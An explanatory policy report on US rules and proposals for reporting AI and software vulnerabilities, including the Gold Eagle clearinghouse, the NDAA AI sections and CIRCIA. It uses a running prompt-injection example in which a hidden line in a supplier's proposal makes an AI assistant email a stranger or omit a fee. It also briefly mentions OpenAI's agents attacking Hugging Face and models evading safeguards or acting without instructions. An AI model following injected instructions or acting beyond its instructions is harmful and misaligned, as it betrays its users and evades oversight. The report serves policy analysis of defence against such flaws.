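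The order puts the Treasury in charge of Gold Eagle and requires it only to consult the other agencies involved, but press accounts disagree about whose project it is. CNN's Hadas Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, describes a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* says the order directs both the Treasury and CISA to set it up. CISA has since taken on a larger role than the order requires. In a fact sheet published on 14 August, it described itself as helping to run the clearinghouse, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The Pentagon's role is the least clear.

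Under the order, the clearinghouse should coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, find and confirm them itself, and coordinate their repair and the distribution of patches. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, so nobody has to send in a report and Gold Eagle can't make a vendor fix anything. The order provides no new money, and the White House says the project uses the government's existing authorities and resources.

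Another section of the order deals with how well AI models can hack. Developers may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. That arrangement is also voluntary, and it doesn't give outsiders a way to report flaws in the model.

### Why the government wanted a clearinghouse

NIST's National Vulnerability Database was already falling behind before Gold Eagle opened. In April 2026 Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that the agency couldn't keep up with new CVEs and that "our backlog keeps increasing too", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*. The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST moved unanalysed CVEs from before 1 March to a "Not Scheduled" category, with some exceptions. This shortens the queue without anyone analysing the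 vulnerabilities removed from it. AI can't be the only cause of the backlog, because submissions had been growing fast for years before the strongest bug-finding models came out.

More recent evidence points to AI. At the CVE Program's forum in July, some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before. Many described duplicates, false alarms and growing backlogs. Participants also found AI useful for reproducing bugs and drafting CVE records, but for most it didn't save enough work to make up for the extra reports. Obvious junk was becoming rarer, but wrong reports now often looked professional, which presumably makes them slower to reject. The figures are rough because they come from a poll that the organisers treated as a trial run, and the respondents had chosen to attend a forum on this problem.

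Daniel Larson of CISA said at the forum that AI tools find flaws in abandoned projects and in components embedded in other products, where it may be unclear who should assign a CVE identifier. A busy supplier may also fail to confirm a finding before the planned publication date.

Hackaday reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in its October 2026 batch, up from nearly 1,000 in September, which was already about ten times the normal monthly number. The company credits AI-driven bug hunting for the increase.

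Attackers use very few of these flaws. CISA had added only 26 Microsoft vulnerabilities to its list of exploited ones so far that year, while the company had published more than 4,000 CVEs. Jerry Gamblin, who studies vulnerability data, argued at the CVE forum that a growing catalogue mostly means people are getting better at finding and recording bugs. That is a good reason not to panic, but someone still has to identify the few that matter quickly. Cybersecurity Dive cites a March estimate by the security firm Mandiant that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit.

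### How a software bug would go through Gold Eagle

Suppose two banks had each used an AI model to search OpenSSH's code, and both had found the bug that let people log in with any long enough password. The bug was real, but nothing suggests that Gold Eagle handled the actual report.

Gold Eagle's organisers want to prevent this duplicated work by coordinating who searches which code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that this can work only for participants. Researchers elsewhere will keep searching whatever they like. She thought the government had a better chance of coordinating its own agencies' searches.

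If both banks search anyway, they can send their reports to an intake platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, helped build. Accounts differ on how this platform relates to VINCE, where CERT/CC and CISA coordinate disclosure. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, describes a separate system that passes selected reports to VINCE. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* places Gold Eagle inside VINCE. A spokesman for the institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE itself would take in the reports. In ExecutiveGov's summary of CISA's announcement, Gold Eagle screens reports and only those that meet CISA's disclosure requirements open a case in VINCE, which best fits K&L Gates' description.

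Screening begins with checking that the bug is real. For the OpenSSH bug, a tester could install an affected version and try to log in with a long password. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks worries about false reports are outdated because companies have become much better at filtering AI output. Many people at the CVE forum would disagree. Both views may be right, since a company with good filters sees better reports than a volunteer with a public inbox.

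Gold Eagle also has to recognise that the two banks have found the same bug. That is easy here because both reports point to the same code and one patch fixes it. The maintainers then handle one case instead of two.

A team of government and industry engineers then decides how urgent the bug is. CERT/CC and CISA already share a method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, that sorts vulnerabilities by urgency without numerical scores. A bug that lets strangers log in to remote machines would rank high. K&L Gates noted in late July that the administration hadn't explained how Gold Eagle would set its priorities.

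Once the case is open in VINCE, analysts can contact the OpenSSH maintainers and agree on an embargo, much as they would for a bug a person had found. When there is a fix, Gold Eagle should help send the details to software vendors, federal agencies and infrastructure operators. At the launch, the administrators were still creating a way to distribute vulnerabilities without leaks, according to a senior official cited in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

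The experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed liked this last step most. The government knows something about which systems hostile states and criminals are trying to attack, and it can advise a water utility that can't install a patch. But the utility can ignore the advice. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to patch, as it did with the OpenSSH bug, but under a separate power.

Gold Eagle won't clear NIST's backlog either, because adding details to published CVEs isn't among the tasks in the executive order. The backlog could grow, since each confirmed report may produce another CVE.

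### Would it accept a flaw in an AI model?

Suppose one of the banks instead wants to report the hidden line in the supplier's proposal, which makes the bank's AI assistant forward an email to a stranger in one run out of fifty. CISA's guidance describes Gold Eagle as a tool for "AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". The phrase refers to how someone found or reported the flaw, not to whether the faulty product is an AI model. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes another line of the guidance: "For traditional vulnerability disclosure, continue to use VINCE." An employee who spotted the hidden line without using AI should therefore report it directly to VINCE.

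The order covers only "software vulnerabilities". CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* applies to industrial control systems, internet-connected devices, medical devices and traditional IT products, and doesn't list AI models.

But none of this expressly excludes a model. The law behind CISA's disclosure programme defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help defeat a security control. A model is arguably software, and the hidden line fits the definition if it defeats a control that should keep the email private. The bank would have a reasonable case for using Gold Eagle if an AI tool had discovered the attack by trying thousands of wordings. CISA doesn't seem to have addressed that situation, so it is safest to assume Gold Eagle wasn't built for it.

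Even if Gold Eagle accepted the report, the screening would work poorly for it. A quick test would probably miss an attack that works so rarely. If another bank reported a hidden line with different wording, it would be hard to tell whether the two reports described the same flaw. There might also be no patch to deliver.

The bank should tell the assistant's developer and report the flaw to CERT/CC through VINCE, either directly or with the FLARE-AI form. The bank loses little by skipping Gold Eagle, because the report can still reach CERT/CC, which runs VINCE.

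A fault in the program that connects the assistant to the mailbox is an ordinary software bug, and Gold Eagle is a suitable channel for reporting it if an AI tool found it. Wiley Rein's alert advises companies to keep reporting break-ins that are already under way through existing incident channels. Gold Eagle would therefore have been the wrong place to report the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but it could have taken a report of the software vulnerabilities the agents used.

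### Results and criticisms

The agencies don't seem to have published any results as of early December 2026. The launch statement reported that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. In August Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline, such as how long patches took before the launch, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the clearinghouse had helped. Microsoft's record batch of patches in October is weak evidence that Gold Eagle has helped, since a large vendor can find and fix its own bugs without a clearinghouse.

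The White House also declined to name the companies involved, describing them only as open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies. SC Media reported that Anthropic was likely to take part. Naming participants might attract hackers, but if the whole list is secret, volunteer maintainers cannot tell which companies may have seen an unfixed bug in their code.

Staffing is a more serious problem. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC couldn't afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Luta Security had already compared a clearinghouse that can't process its reports to "an organism without a digestive system". Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, wanted the government to restore CISA's lost staff and partnerships instead of creating something new.

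CISA plans to handle the extra reports by building new tools around VINCE, according to GovCIO Media & Research. These should help with sorting and duplicates. But open-source maintainers at the CVE forum said automation had done little to reduce their manual work. People also still have to negotiate embargoes when vendors disagree. CERT/CC will probably need more analysts if Gold Eagle sends it many valid reports.

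Critics also question the Treasury's leadership. Large banks were among the first to use Mythos, Anthropic's bug-finding model, which may explain the choice, but finders and vendors have worked with CERT/CC and CISA for much longer. CISA helps run the clearinghouse, which partly answers this concern. Another worry is that a large store of unfixed vulnerabilities in VINCE would be very attractive to hackers. The official who promised to prevent leaks was talking about distribution, so the promise doesn't settle how well the store can resist a break-in.

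Several industry groups have started similar projects, including Akrites at the Linux Foundation and Athena at Lorenc's company. Stamos thinks the private sector is already doing the job well. CISA says Gold Eagle will supplement such work. Lorenc hopes the projects can cooperate, but he doubts that most finders will go to the government first. He expects them to use Gold Eagle when a flaw needs national coordination, which would be a smaller and more manageable job than the one the executive order describes.

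Companies still don't know how well the law protects them if they report an unfixed flaw. The senior official at the launch said Gold Eagle depended on the 2015 information-sharing law, which now expires on 11 December, and would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that the law, even while in force, covers a report sent through a university-run platform, because a court might not treat that as sharing with the federal government. The firm suggests also looking at a separate federal programme that protects critical infrastructure information from public release and regulatory use.

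Individual finders have weaker protection. K&L Gates points out that a later administration could withdraw the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research, and that the policy doesn't affect state computer-crime laws.

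## What does defence legislation require the Pentagon to report?

Defence contractors must report certain cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, but no defence law seems to require anyone to report a flaw in an AI model as such. In the NDAA for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security rules for AI. Section 1501 of the House bill for fiscal 2027 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026.

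### The contractor rule and the 2026 law

The 72-hour rule is a standard clause in defence contracts, long known as DFARS 252.204-7012. It defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks that compromise or could harm a system or its information. A contractor must report an incident that affects sensitive unclassified defence information, the systems that hold it, or support that the contract describes as operationally critical. The contractor must also keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the Pentagon wants to examine them.

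Suppose an AI assistant at an aircraft-parts company reads the supplier's proposal with the hidden line. If the line makes the assistant email technical drawings to a stranger, the company has to report it, because sensitive information has left its system. If the line only makes the assistant leave a fee out of its summary, it is doubtful whether the rule applies. If an employee finds the weakness in a test and nobody has exploited it, there is no incident to report. When the model runs on its developer's servers, images of the company's own computers may not show which version of the model wrote the summary.

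President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 NDAA on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI, and the legal research group LawAI notes that many of them are meant to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Sections 1512 and 1513 deal with security.

Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on securing AI systems against threats such as prompt injection, jailbreaks and tampering. The Pentagon also had to report on the threats and its security measures by 31 August, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The policy should therefore cover attacks like the hidden line. But section 1512 didn't create a central programme to collect reports of successful attacks, or of weaknesses that staff notice before anyone uses them.

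Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for companies that supply it with AI. The framework covers risks such as disloyal employees, supply-chain tampering and theft of models, and the Pentagon can write it into contracts. These requirements help protect models from theft and alteration, but they do much less to protect a user whose assistant follows a stranger's instructions, which can happen even when nobody has altered the model.

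The Pentagon also had to update Congress on the framework by 16 June. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met any of these deadlines, partly because the reports go to congressional committees, which don't have to publish them. The House proposal for a reporting programme came out in May, before any of the deadlines had passed, so it isn't evidence that the Pentagon missed them.

LawAI also highlights a requirement for a standard way to assess the AI models the Pentagon already uses. Such an assessment could reveal the weakness behind the hidden line if testers ran the attack often enough, but it wouldn't collect reports from the people who use the models every day.

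Congress reuses section numbers from year to year, so these provisions are easy to confuse. Section 1501 of the 2026 law is about planning at US Cyber Command, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The House's 2027 bill has its own sections 1512 and 1513, which cover the rapid deployment of AI models and policy on autonomous weapons.

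### What the Pentagon programme would cover

Section 1501 of the House bill would add a section 2224b to title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces. This analysis uses the text that a subcommittee published in May, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The full committee and the House had the chance to amend it before the House passed the bill in July, so some clauses may have changed.

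The Secretary of Defense would have to set up the programme and choose an official to run it. The official would collect reports in a standard form, look for recurring problems, and issue alerts and recommendations. The findings should influence which AI systems the Pentagon buys, how it tests them and where it uses them.

An event counts as a "covered AI incident" if an AI system does any of the following:

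- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside approved safety, legal or mission guardrails
- materially degrades mission performance or reliability, either in real use or in a realistic test
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm of this kind

This definition is wider than the usual meaning of "incident" because it includes near misses and some failed tests. For example, if an AI system for planning supply convoys fails badly in a realistic exercise, staff should report it even though no real convoy was involved.

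A "covered AI vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or systemic issue in an AI system or a related component that could materially harm mission performance, compromise the system's integrity, create a safety risk or cause unauthorised or unintended behaviour. Unintended behaviour is the widest category, since nearly every flaw in a model can cause it. The word "materially" appears to limit only the effect on mission performance.

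A model that marks down one group of soldiers when ranking them for promotion would probably qualify as a systemic issue that causes unintended behaviour. But a lawyer could argue that "exploitable" applies to systemic issues too, and that a bias doesn't qualify because nobody can exploit it. The Pentagon could remove this doubt with one sentence in its regulations.

"Related component" covers the software around a model, such as the program that connects an assistant to a mailbox. A flaw in ordinary software wouldn't count just because an AI tool found it. The OpenSSH bug, for example, would fall under the programme only if an AI system depended on OpenSSH in a way that mattered.

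Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) points out that the bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law and doesn't define "AI system". The 2020 definition covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A chatbot that summarises offers for a buyer should fit, though Congress wrote the definition before such products were common.

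The programme is also limited to problems arising from AI "within the Department of Defense". If a bank finds a flaw in a commercial model that the Pentagon also uses, section 1501 wouldn't require the bank or the developer to tell the Pentagon, which would have to hear about the flaw from someone else or discover it independently.

### Reporting a hidden instruction

Suppose a contracting officer at an Air Force base asks the Pentagon's AI assistant to summarise a supplier's spare-parts proposal that contains the hidden line. The assistant follows the line in about one run in fifty, including this one. The officer reads the proposal too and notices that the summary omits the cancellation fee.

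The weakness is a covered vulnerability, since a supplier could exploit it and the assistant did something its users never intended. Whether the event is also a covered incident is less clear. The officer caught the mistake before it did any harm, and an unexpected fee on an order for spare parts may not be "significant" enough to count as a near miss. The assistant did leave its guardrails if the Pentagon had approved a rule against following instructions in documents, but without a written rule the event might not count. The FLARE-AI form avoids this difficulty by including implicit policies in its definition of a flaw. The uncertainty matters little here, because the officer can report the weakness to the same official as a vulnerability.

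The official's staff would then need the proposal, the officer's request and the exact version of the model. Section 1501 requires a way to get timely access to relevant logs, system data and model information. This is one of the best parts of the proposed legislation, because model flaws are hard to reproduce. With good logs, staff could look for other documents that had misled the assistant, rather than relying only on running the same proposal through it 150 times.

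However, the bill doesn't define "model information". It could mean a version number, the results of safety tests or the weights, which a developer would be very reluctant to hand over. The bill also doesn't directly require developers to supply anything. If a developer holds the logs on its own servers, the Pentagon will probably have to get access to them through its contract.

Next, the official would decide whether the flaw needs a response across the whole department, within one programme or only locally. In principle this depends on the response needed, not on how serious the flaw is, though the two will often go together. A local response might be enough if only one office used the assistant. But *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil tool to reach millions of service members, civilian employees and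 contractors, so a flaw in that tool should get a department-wide response.

The required response depends on this choice. For a local matter, section 1501 doesn't require the official to coordinate any response. For a programme-level or department-wide matter, the official coordinates whatever response the Secretary considers appropriate, such as repairs, new tests or limits on where people may use the system. Only a department-wide matter requires a written corrective action plan and validation that the plan's measures are in place "before continued operational use".

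Read literally, this means that the Pentagon would have to stop using the assistant until someone had checked the measures. That could be right for a system that helps choose targets, but it would be drastic for a flaw that spoils a few summaries of proposals. The official would be under great pressure to avoid the suspension by treating the flaw as a programme-level matter. The provision has no waiver. Elsewhere, the subcommittee's draft would ban the Pentagon from acquiring unvalidated quantum computers but let the Secretary waive the ban if he told Congress within 15 days. A similar waiver here would reduce the temptation to choose a lower category.

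The validation also checks only whether the measures are in place, not whether they work. If the developer adds a filter for white text, the assistant can go back into service once someone confirms that the filter is running. A supplier who hides the same instruction in a tiny grey footnote may still succeed. The Secretary can order new tests but doesn't have to. Negotiators could close much of this gap by requiring a test of the fix against reworded versions of the attack, with enough trials to detect a low success rate.

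### Who outside the Pentagon would learn of it?

The Pentagon wouldn't have to tell the assistant's developer about the hidden line. It probably would if it wanted the developer to retrain the model, but it could also filter the documents itself and say nothing. It also wouldn't have to tell CISA, CERT/CC, other federal agencies or anyone else who uses the model. A hospital's assistant built on the same model could therefore still have the flaw long after the Air Force had dealt with it.

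A transferable flaw would be worse, because other developers might need to know about it too. The Pentagon's relations with those developers vary widely. In May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on its classified networks. It left out Anthropic after a dispute over how the military could use Claude, and Vincent reported in October that the dispute was continuing. If the hidden line also worked on Claude, it would be unwise to rely on the Pentagon to warn Anthropic informally.

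The official could still alert outsiders, because the bill allows alerts and encourages sharing lessons "as appropriate". CERT/CC could then contact the affected companies. Section 1501 doesn't prevent this, but it would happen only if that one official thought an alert was worth sending.

The bill would require the Pentagon to report on the programme to the congressional armed services and appropriations committees every year from 2027 to 2031. Each report would give the number of incidents and vulnerabilities in each category, the main trends, what the Pentagon had done about them and any changes it recommended. An individual vulnerability might be counted only as one in a total of several hundred. The reports would have to be unclassified, apart from an optional classified annex, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish them.

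There are good reasons for some secrecy. An enemy who learned that a military AI assistant follows hidden instructions could plant such instructions in captured or leaked documents. Records from a classified network may themselves be classified, so the Pentagon couldn't simply forward them to a developer's support team. Intelligence agencies may also want to keep a flaw secret so that they can use it against others. In 2017 the White House published rules, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding when agencies should tell a vendor about a newly discovered flaw and when they may keep it secret. Section 1501 doesn't mention that process, so it is unclear how it would apply to a weakness in a model.

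These reasons justify exceptions, but they don't justify having no duty to notify anyone. The Pentagon could describe the hidden-line attack to the developer without revealing which base used the assistant or what the base was buying. A sensible rule would require prompt notice to the developer, and to CISA if the flaw might affect civilian users, unless a senior official recorded a national security reason for delay.

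The bill's protected process is for service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors, so outside researchers would have no channel of their own. The Pentagon already runs a vulnerability disclosure programme that accepts reports from the public, but it is meant for the department's publicly accessible systems. A university researcher who found the hidden-line flaw in the commercial version of the assistant couldn't test the military version and might not know that one existed. The researcher's best option would be to tell the developer and CERT/CC, and to say that government users may have the same problem.

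### Who must report, and how soon?

Under section 1501, the Secretary must require "prompt reporting" of every covered incident and vulnerability. The bill doesn't specify who must report, and Wiley Rein also found this unclear. The duty could fall on the officer who notices the missing fee, the office that manages the assistant, the company that supplies it or all of them. If the Pentagon left the question open, the officer might assume the company had reported the flaw when the company knew nothing about it.

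The bill sets no deadline in hours or days, no penalty for failing to report and no date by which the programme must start. The first annual report would be due in 2027, which would put some pressure on the Pentagon to have the programme under way by then.

Two Senate bills are more specific. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (2026), on 2 June. Its incident rules would apply to contractors that develop AI for the Pentagon, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. A contractor would have to report the date of the incident, the systems affected, its steps to contain the problem, and whether anyone had accessed or altered the model's weights or data. The Secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees.

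Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks later proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent reports that it would apply mainly to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material.

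| Rule or proposal | Who reports | Deadline | Does it cover flaws in models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72-hour contractor clause, in force | Contractors that hold sensitive defence information or provide critical support | 72 hours from discovery | Only when there is a cyber incident |
| House section 1501 | Not specified | "Prompt" | Yes, with a wide definition |
| Gillibrand's S. 4656 | Contractors that develop AI for the Pentagon | 72 hours or 7 days, depending on the incident | When they lead to certain incidents |
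| Banks and Gillibrand's bill | Mainly companies with AI deals of $100 million or more | 72 hours for national security incidents; 7 days for material vulnerabilities | Yes, if material |

The word "prompt" has some advantages over a fixed deadline. Theft of weights is usually recognisable as an emergency, while an odd summary may take weeks to understand. If every odd summary had to be reported within 72 hours, the official would receive many reports from people who did not yet know whether they had found a problem. "Prompt" also lets the Pentagon set different deadlines for a weapon and an office assistant.

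Without a fixed time limit, however, a busy programme office can call almost any delay "prompt". The seven-day limit in the Banks and Gillibrand bill has a similar weakness, because it begins only when the company discovers that the problem is material, and the company can delay that judgement. It would be better to require a brief notice within a few days of a credible report, even if nobody has reproduced the flaw, and a fuller account later. Otherwise, early signs like those OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face break-in might not trigger the deadline.

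The Banks and Gillibrand bill would also make companies describe past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. These disclosures could warn the Pentagon of a flaw before its own staff ran into it, which section 1501 doesn't do. But the $100 million threshold might exclude a small company that builds an assistant on someone else's model. In the spare parts case, that company might be the one that made the assistant rely too heavily on suppliers' documents.

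### Would reporters be safe?

Section 1501 would require the Pentagon to set up a protected process for reports made in good faith. If someone used the process, the Pentagon couldn't take personnel action, contract action or other retaliatory action against them "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley Rein warns that this may protect contractors less than they hope.

The word "alone" is the main difficulty. Suppose the contracting officer reports the flaw and then receives a poor appraisal from a manager who was proud of the assistant. If the manager cited a late form as well as the report, the Pentagon could argue that the report wasn't the only reason for the appraisal. Whistleblower laws often require employees to show only that the report contributed to the punishment, which is easier to prove.

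The drafters may have had companies in mind. If a developer reports that its assistant doesn't work, the Pentagon has to be able to demand repairs or withhold payment. A company shouldn't escape the consequences of selling a bad product by being the first to report it. The word "alone" lets the Pentagon act on the defect, but it also gives a company a reason to keep quiet about defects nobody else has noticed. Separate rules for employees and companies would work better, with strong protection for individual employees and a narrower promise that companies wouldn't be penalised merely for making a report.

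The bill restrains only the Pentagon, so the company that sells the assistant would not break section 1501 by firing an engineer who reported the flaw. Another law forbids defence contractors to punish employees who report matters such as gross waste, violations of law related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A tendency to write misleading summaries may not fit any of these. This gap is serious because the engineer probably knows more about the flaw than anyone in the Air Force.

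The protection against retaliation also covers only reports made through the protected process. The bill doesn't specify how that process relates to the reports the Secretary must require people to make. If the Pentagon built two channels, someone who used the compulsory one might have less protection than someone who reported voluntarily. Trade secrets might also be less protected outside the protected process, because the specific duty to protect submitted information applies only within it. For logs and other reports, the bill gives only a general instruction to "emphasize" protecting sensitive and proprietary information. The Pentagon could solve both problems by using one channel for everything.

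The bill doesn't require anonymity either. The subcommittee wanted the programme to borrow from existing safety reporting systems, and aviation has a good example. Pilots and others can report near misses to a NASA programme that removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise accidental violations if the person reported them in time. A similar promise might persuade soldiers to admit they relied on a bad answer, when many would otherwise correct the summary without reporting the error.

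### Are the definitions too broad?

Wiley Rein calls the definitions "incredibly broad" and notes that they extend beyond cybersecurity to harms the bill doesn't define. It expects extra work for contractors and thinks some may hesitate to show the Pentagon unfinished models if each weakness could be reported. The firm advises government contractors, so it has an interest in lighter rules. But the concern is reasonable, because early versions of a model have many flaws and the Pentagon benefits from seeing them before buying. The bill covers development and testing, with no exception for prototypes.

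The number of reports could also become unmanageable. If 500,000 people each asked the Pentagon's assistant ten questions a week, and one answer in 10,000 went outside an approved guardrail, that one product would produce 500 incidents a week, or about 26,000 a year. The bill requires reports of "any" covered incident, so the official would have no clear power to ignore the small ones. Software could group similar reports, but people would have to examine many of the groups. Section 1501 itself provides no money for staff.

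The argument for a broad definition is that nobody knows in advance which small failures matter. Forty misleading summaries from different bases, all involving proposals from the same supplier, would suggest fraud, but the Pentagon would notice the pattern only if people reported each case, however trivial it seemed alone. A definition limited to attacks would also miss an assistant that invents maintenance instructions, which could hurt someone. The proposal is one of the few that would cover such flaws.

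The case for covering a broad range of flaws is stronger for voluntary reports than for mandatory ones. The Pentagon could accept reports of any flaw through the protected process, but require them only when harm has occurred, when someone could use the flaw against a mission, or when the same failure keeps recurring. Developers could list a prototype's known weaknesses in one document and update it before delivery. Negotiators would probably have to change the word "any" or let the Secretary set thresholds to allow this.

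Wiley Rein also sees section 1501 as a possible model for other agencies, because no federal programme comprehensively tracks AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The section does not address vendors or outside researchers, so a civilian agency that copied its text would have the same gap.

### The bill in Congress

The House bill dates from 13 May 2026. The subcommittee's proposals came out two weeks later, and the full House Armed Services Committee approved the bill late on 4 June after heated debates about the Iran war and other matters, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The committee reported it to the House on 15 June, according to the text on Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed it on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. The Pentagon programme was one section of an enormous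 bill, so the close vote is poor evidence of members' views on it.

The Senate committee reported its own version, S. 4784, on the same day in June. Section 1501 of that bill concerns space systems, according to Bill Sponsor's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026). The Senate's attempt to open debate on the bill failed on 14 July.

It is unclear whether the Senate version has a counterpart to the Pentagon programme. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described language in the NDAA that would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats. This would overlap with section 1501 if an employee secretly altered a model, but the hidden line doesn't involve an insider. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance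 on insider threats to AI contractors. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate committee also included rules on autonomous weapons and a study of whether AI erodes soldiers' skills. If the Senate has no equivalent, its negotiators could accept the House programme, drop it or combine it with the contractor duties Banks and Gillibrand want.

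The November elections made a deal more urgent for Republicans. Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defence bill's prospects uncertain and described total defence spending as the hardest question, followed closely by Iran. Senator Tim Kaine told reporters he expected the NDAA and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

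In early December, negotiators were working on a stopgap bill to fund the government into late March and hadn't settled whether it would include the defence bill (NDAA), according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits on Iran*. Some Democrats wanted the package to ban spending on offensive operations against Iran. Richman reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said the NDAA was far enough along to pass if it could be attached to another bill.

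The fate of section 1501 therefore depends on a text that could appear within days. Negotiators could keep the programme but change who reports, how soon and to whom. If Congress passes no defence bill before its term ends in early January, the House and Senate versions will expire, and the programme's supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

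## Who else must report AI flaws to the federal government?

No federal law imposes a general duty to report flaws in AI models. Civilian agencies must accept outsiders' reports about their public systems and pass some of them on to CISA. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to report serious cyber incidents once CISA finishes a regulation it has delayed. For AI developers, reporting to the federal government is mostly voluntary. But California already requires them to report the worst incidents to the state, and New York will do the same from January 2027.

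### Civilian agencies

CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01, issued in September 2020, gave each civilian agency 180 days to publish a disclosure policy and two years to extend it to every internet-accessible system. The directive doesn't bind the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or private companies.

Its terms are more favorable to finders than those of most AI companies. An agency must promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research and must let people report anonymously. It can't limit testing to registered researchers or US citizens, and it can ask a finder to keep quiet only for a reasonable, limited time. It also can't submit these reports to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under which the government may keep flaws secret.

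The directive doesn't mention AI, so coverage depends on where the system runs. A chatbot on a benefits agency's public website is in scope. The assistant that the same agency's buyers use to summarise suppliers' proposals probably isn't, because outsiders can't log in to it. This is awkward because a supplier can still attack the assistant by sending a file with the hidden line in it.

The agency may also rent the model from a developer. Under CISA's template for agency policies, finders are to report flaws in a vendor's systems to the vendor, so they may still face the developer's own rules, which often exclude jailbreaks.

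The directive defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. That clearly includes a flaw that lets someone get another claimant's records from a chatbot, but probably not one that causes a chatbot to tell eligible people they don't qualify for a benefit, although the second flaw may hurt far more people.

Agencies must immediately tell CISA about a credible report of a new vulnerability in a commercial product if it is likely to affect others in government or industry. If a finder showed that the hidden line worked on a commercial model behind an agency's public chatbot, the agency should warn CISA, which could bring in CERT/CC and the other vendors. The proposed Pentagon programme has no such duty. But the agencies' duty depends on an outsider first sending a report, and on someone at the agency recognising the model's odd behaviour as a security problem.

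### Critical infrastructure operators

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require organisations such as hospitals, banks and water utilities to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA. They will have to report an incident within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 would cover more than 316,000 organisations.

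Congress set an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, but CISA missed it and moved its target to May 2026. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) said that the country still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, four years after the law passed. CISA doesn't seem to have issued the final rule by early December, and the reporting duty doesn't begin until it does.

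CIRCIA covers incidents but not vulnerabilities, and it excludes events that threaten a system without actually compromising it. A hospital that discovers in a test that the hidden line makes its assistant forward patient records doesn't have to report it under CIRCIA. If an attacker uses the line to steal 10,000 records, the hospital probably has to report the theft and describe the vulnerability the attacker exploited. A single forwarded email probably wouldn't count as a substantial incident. CISA could therefore learn of a serious flaw in a model through CIRCIA, but only after someone had used it to do a lot of damage.

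This limit is reasonable because a large hospital runs a lot of software with known, unpatched bugs, and reporting each one would overwhelm CISA. Anyone who stole the reports would also have a list of vulnerable systems across the country. A hospital usually can't fix the product itself, so it makes more sense to tell the vendor.

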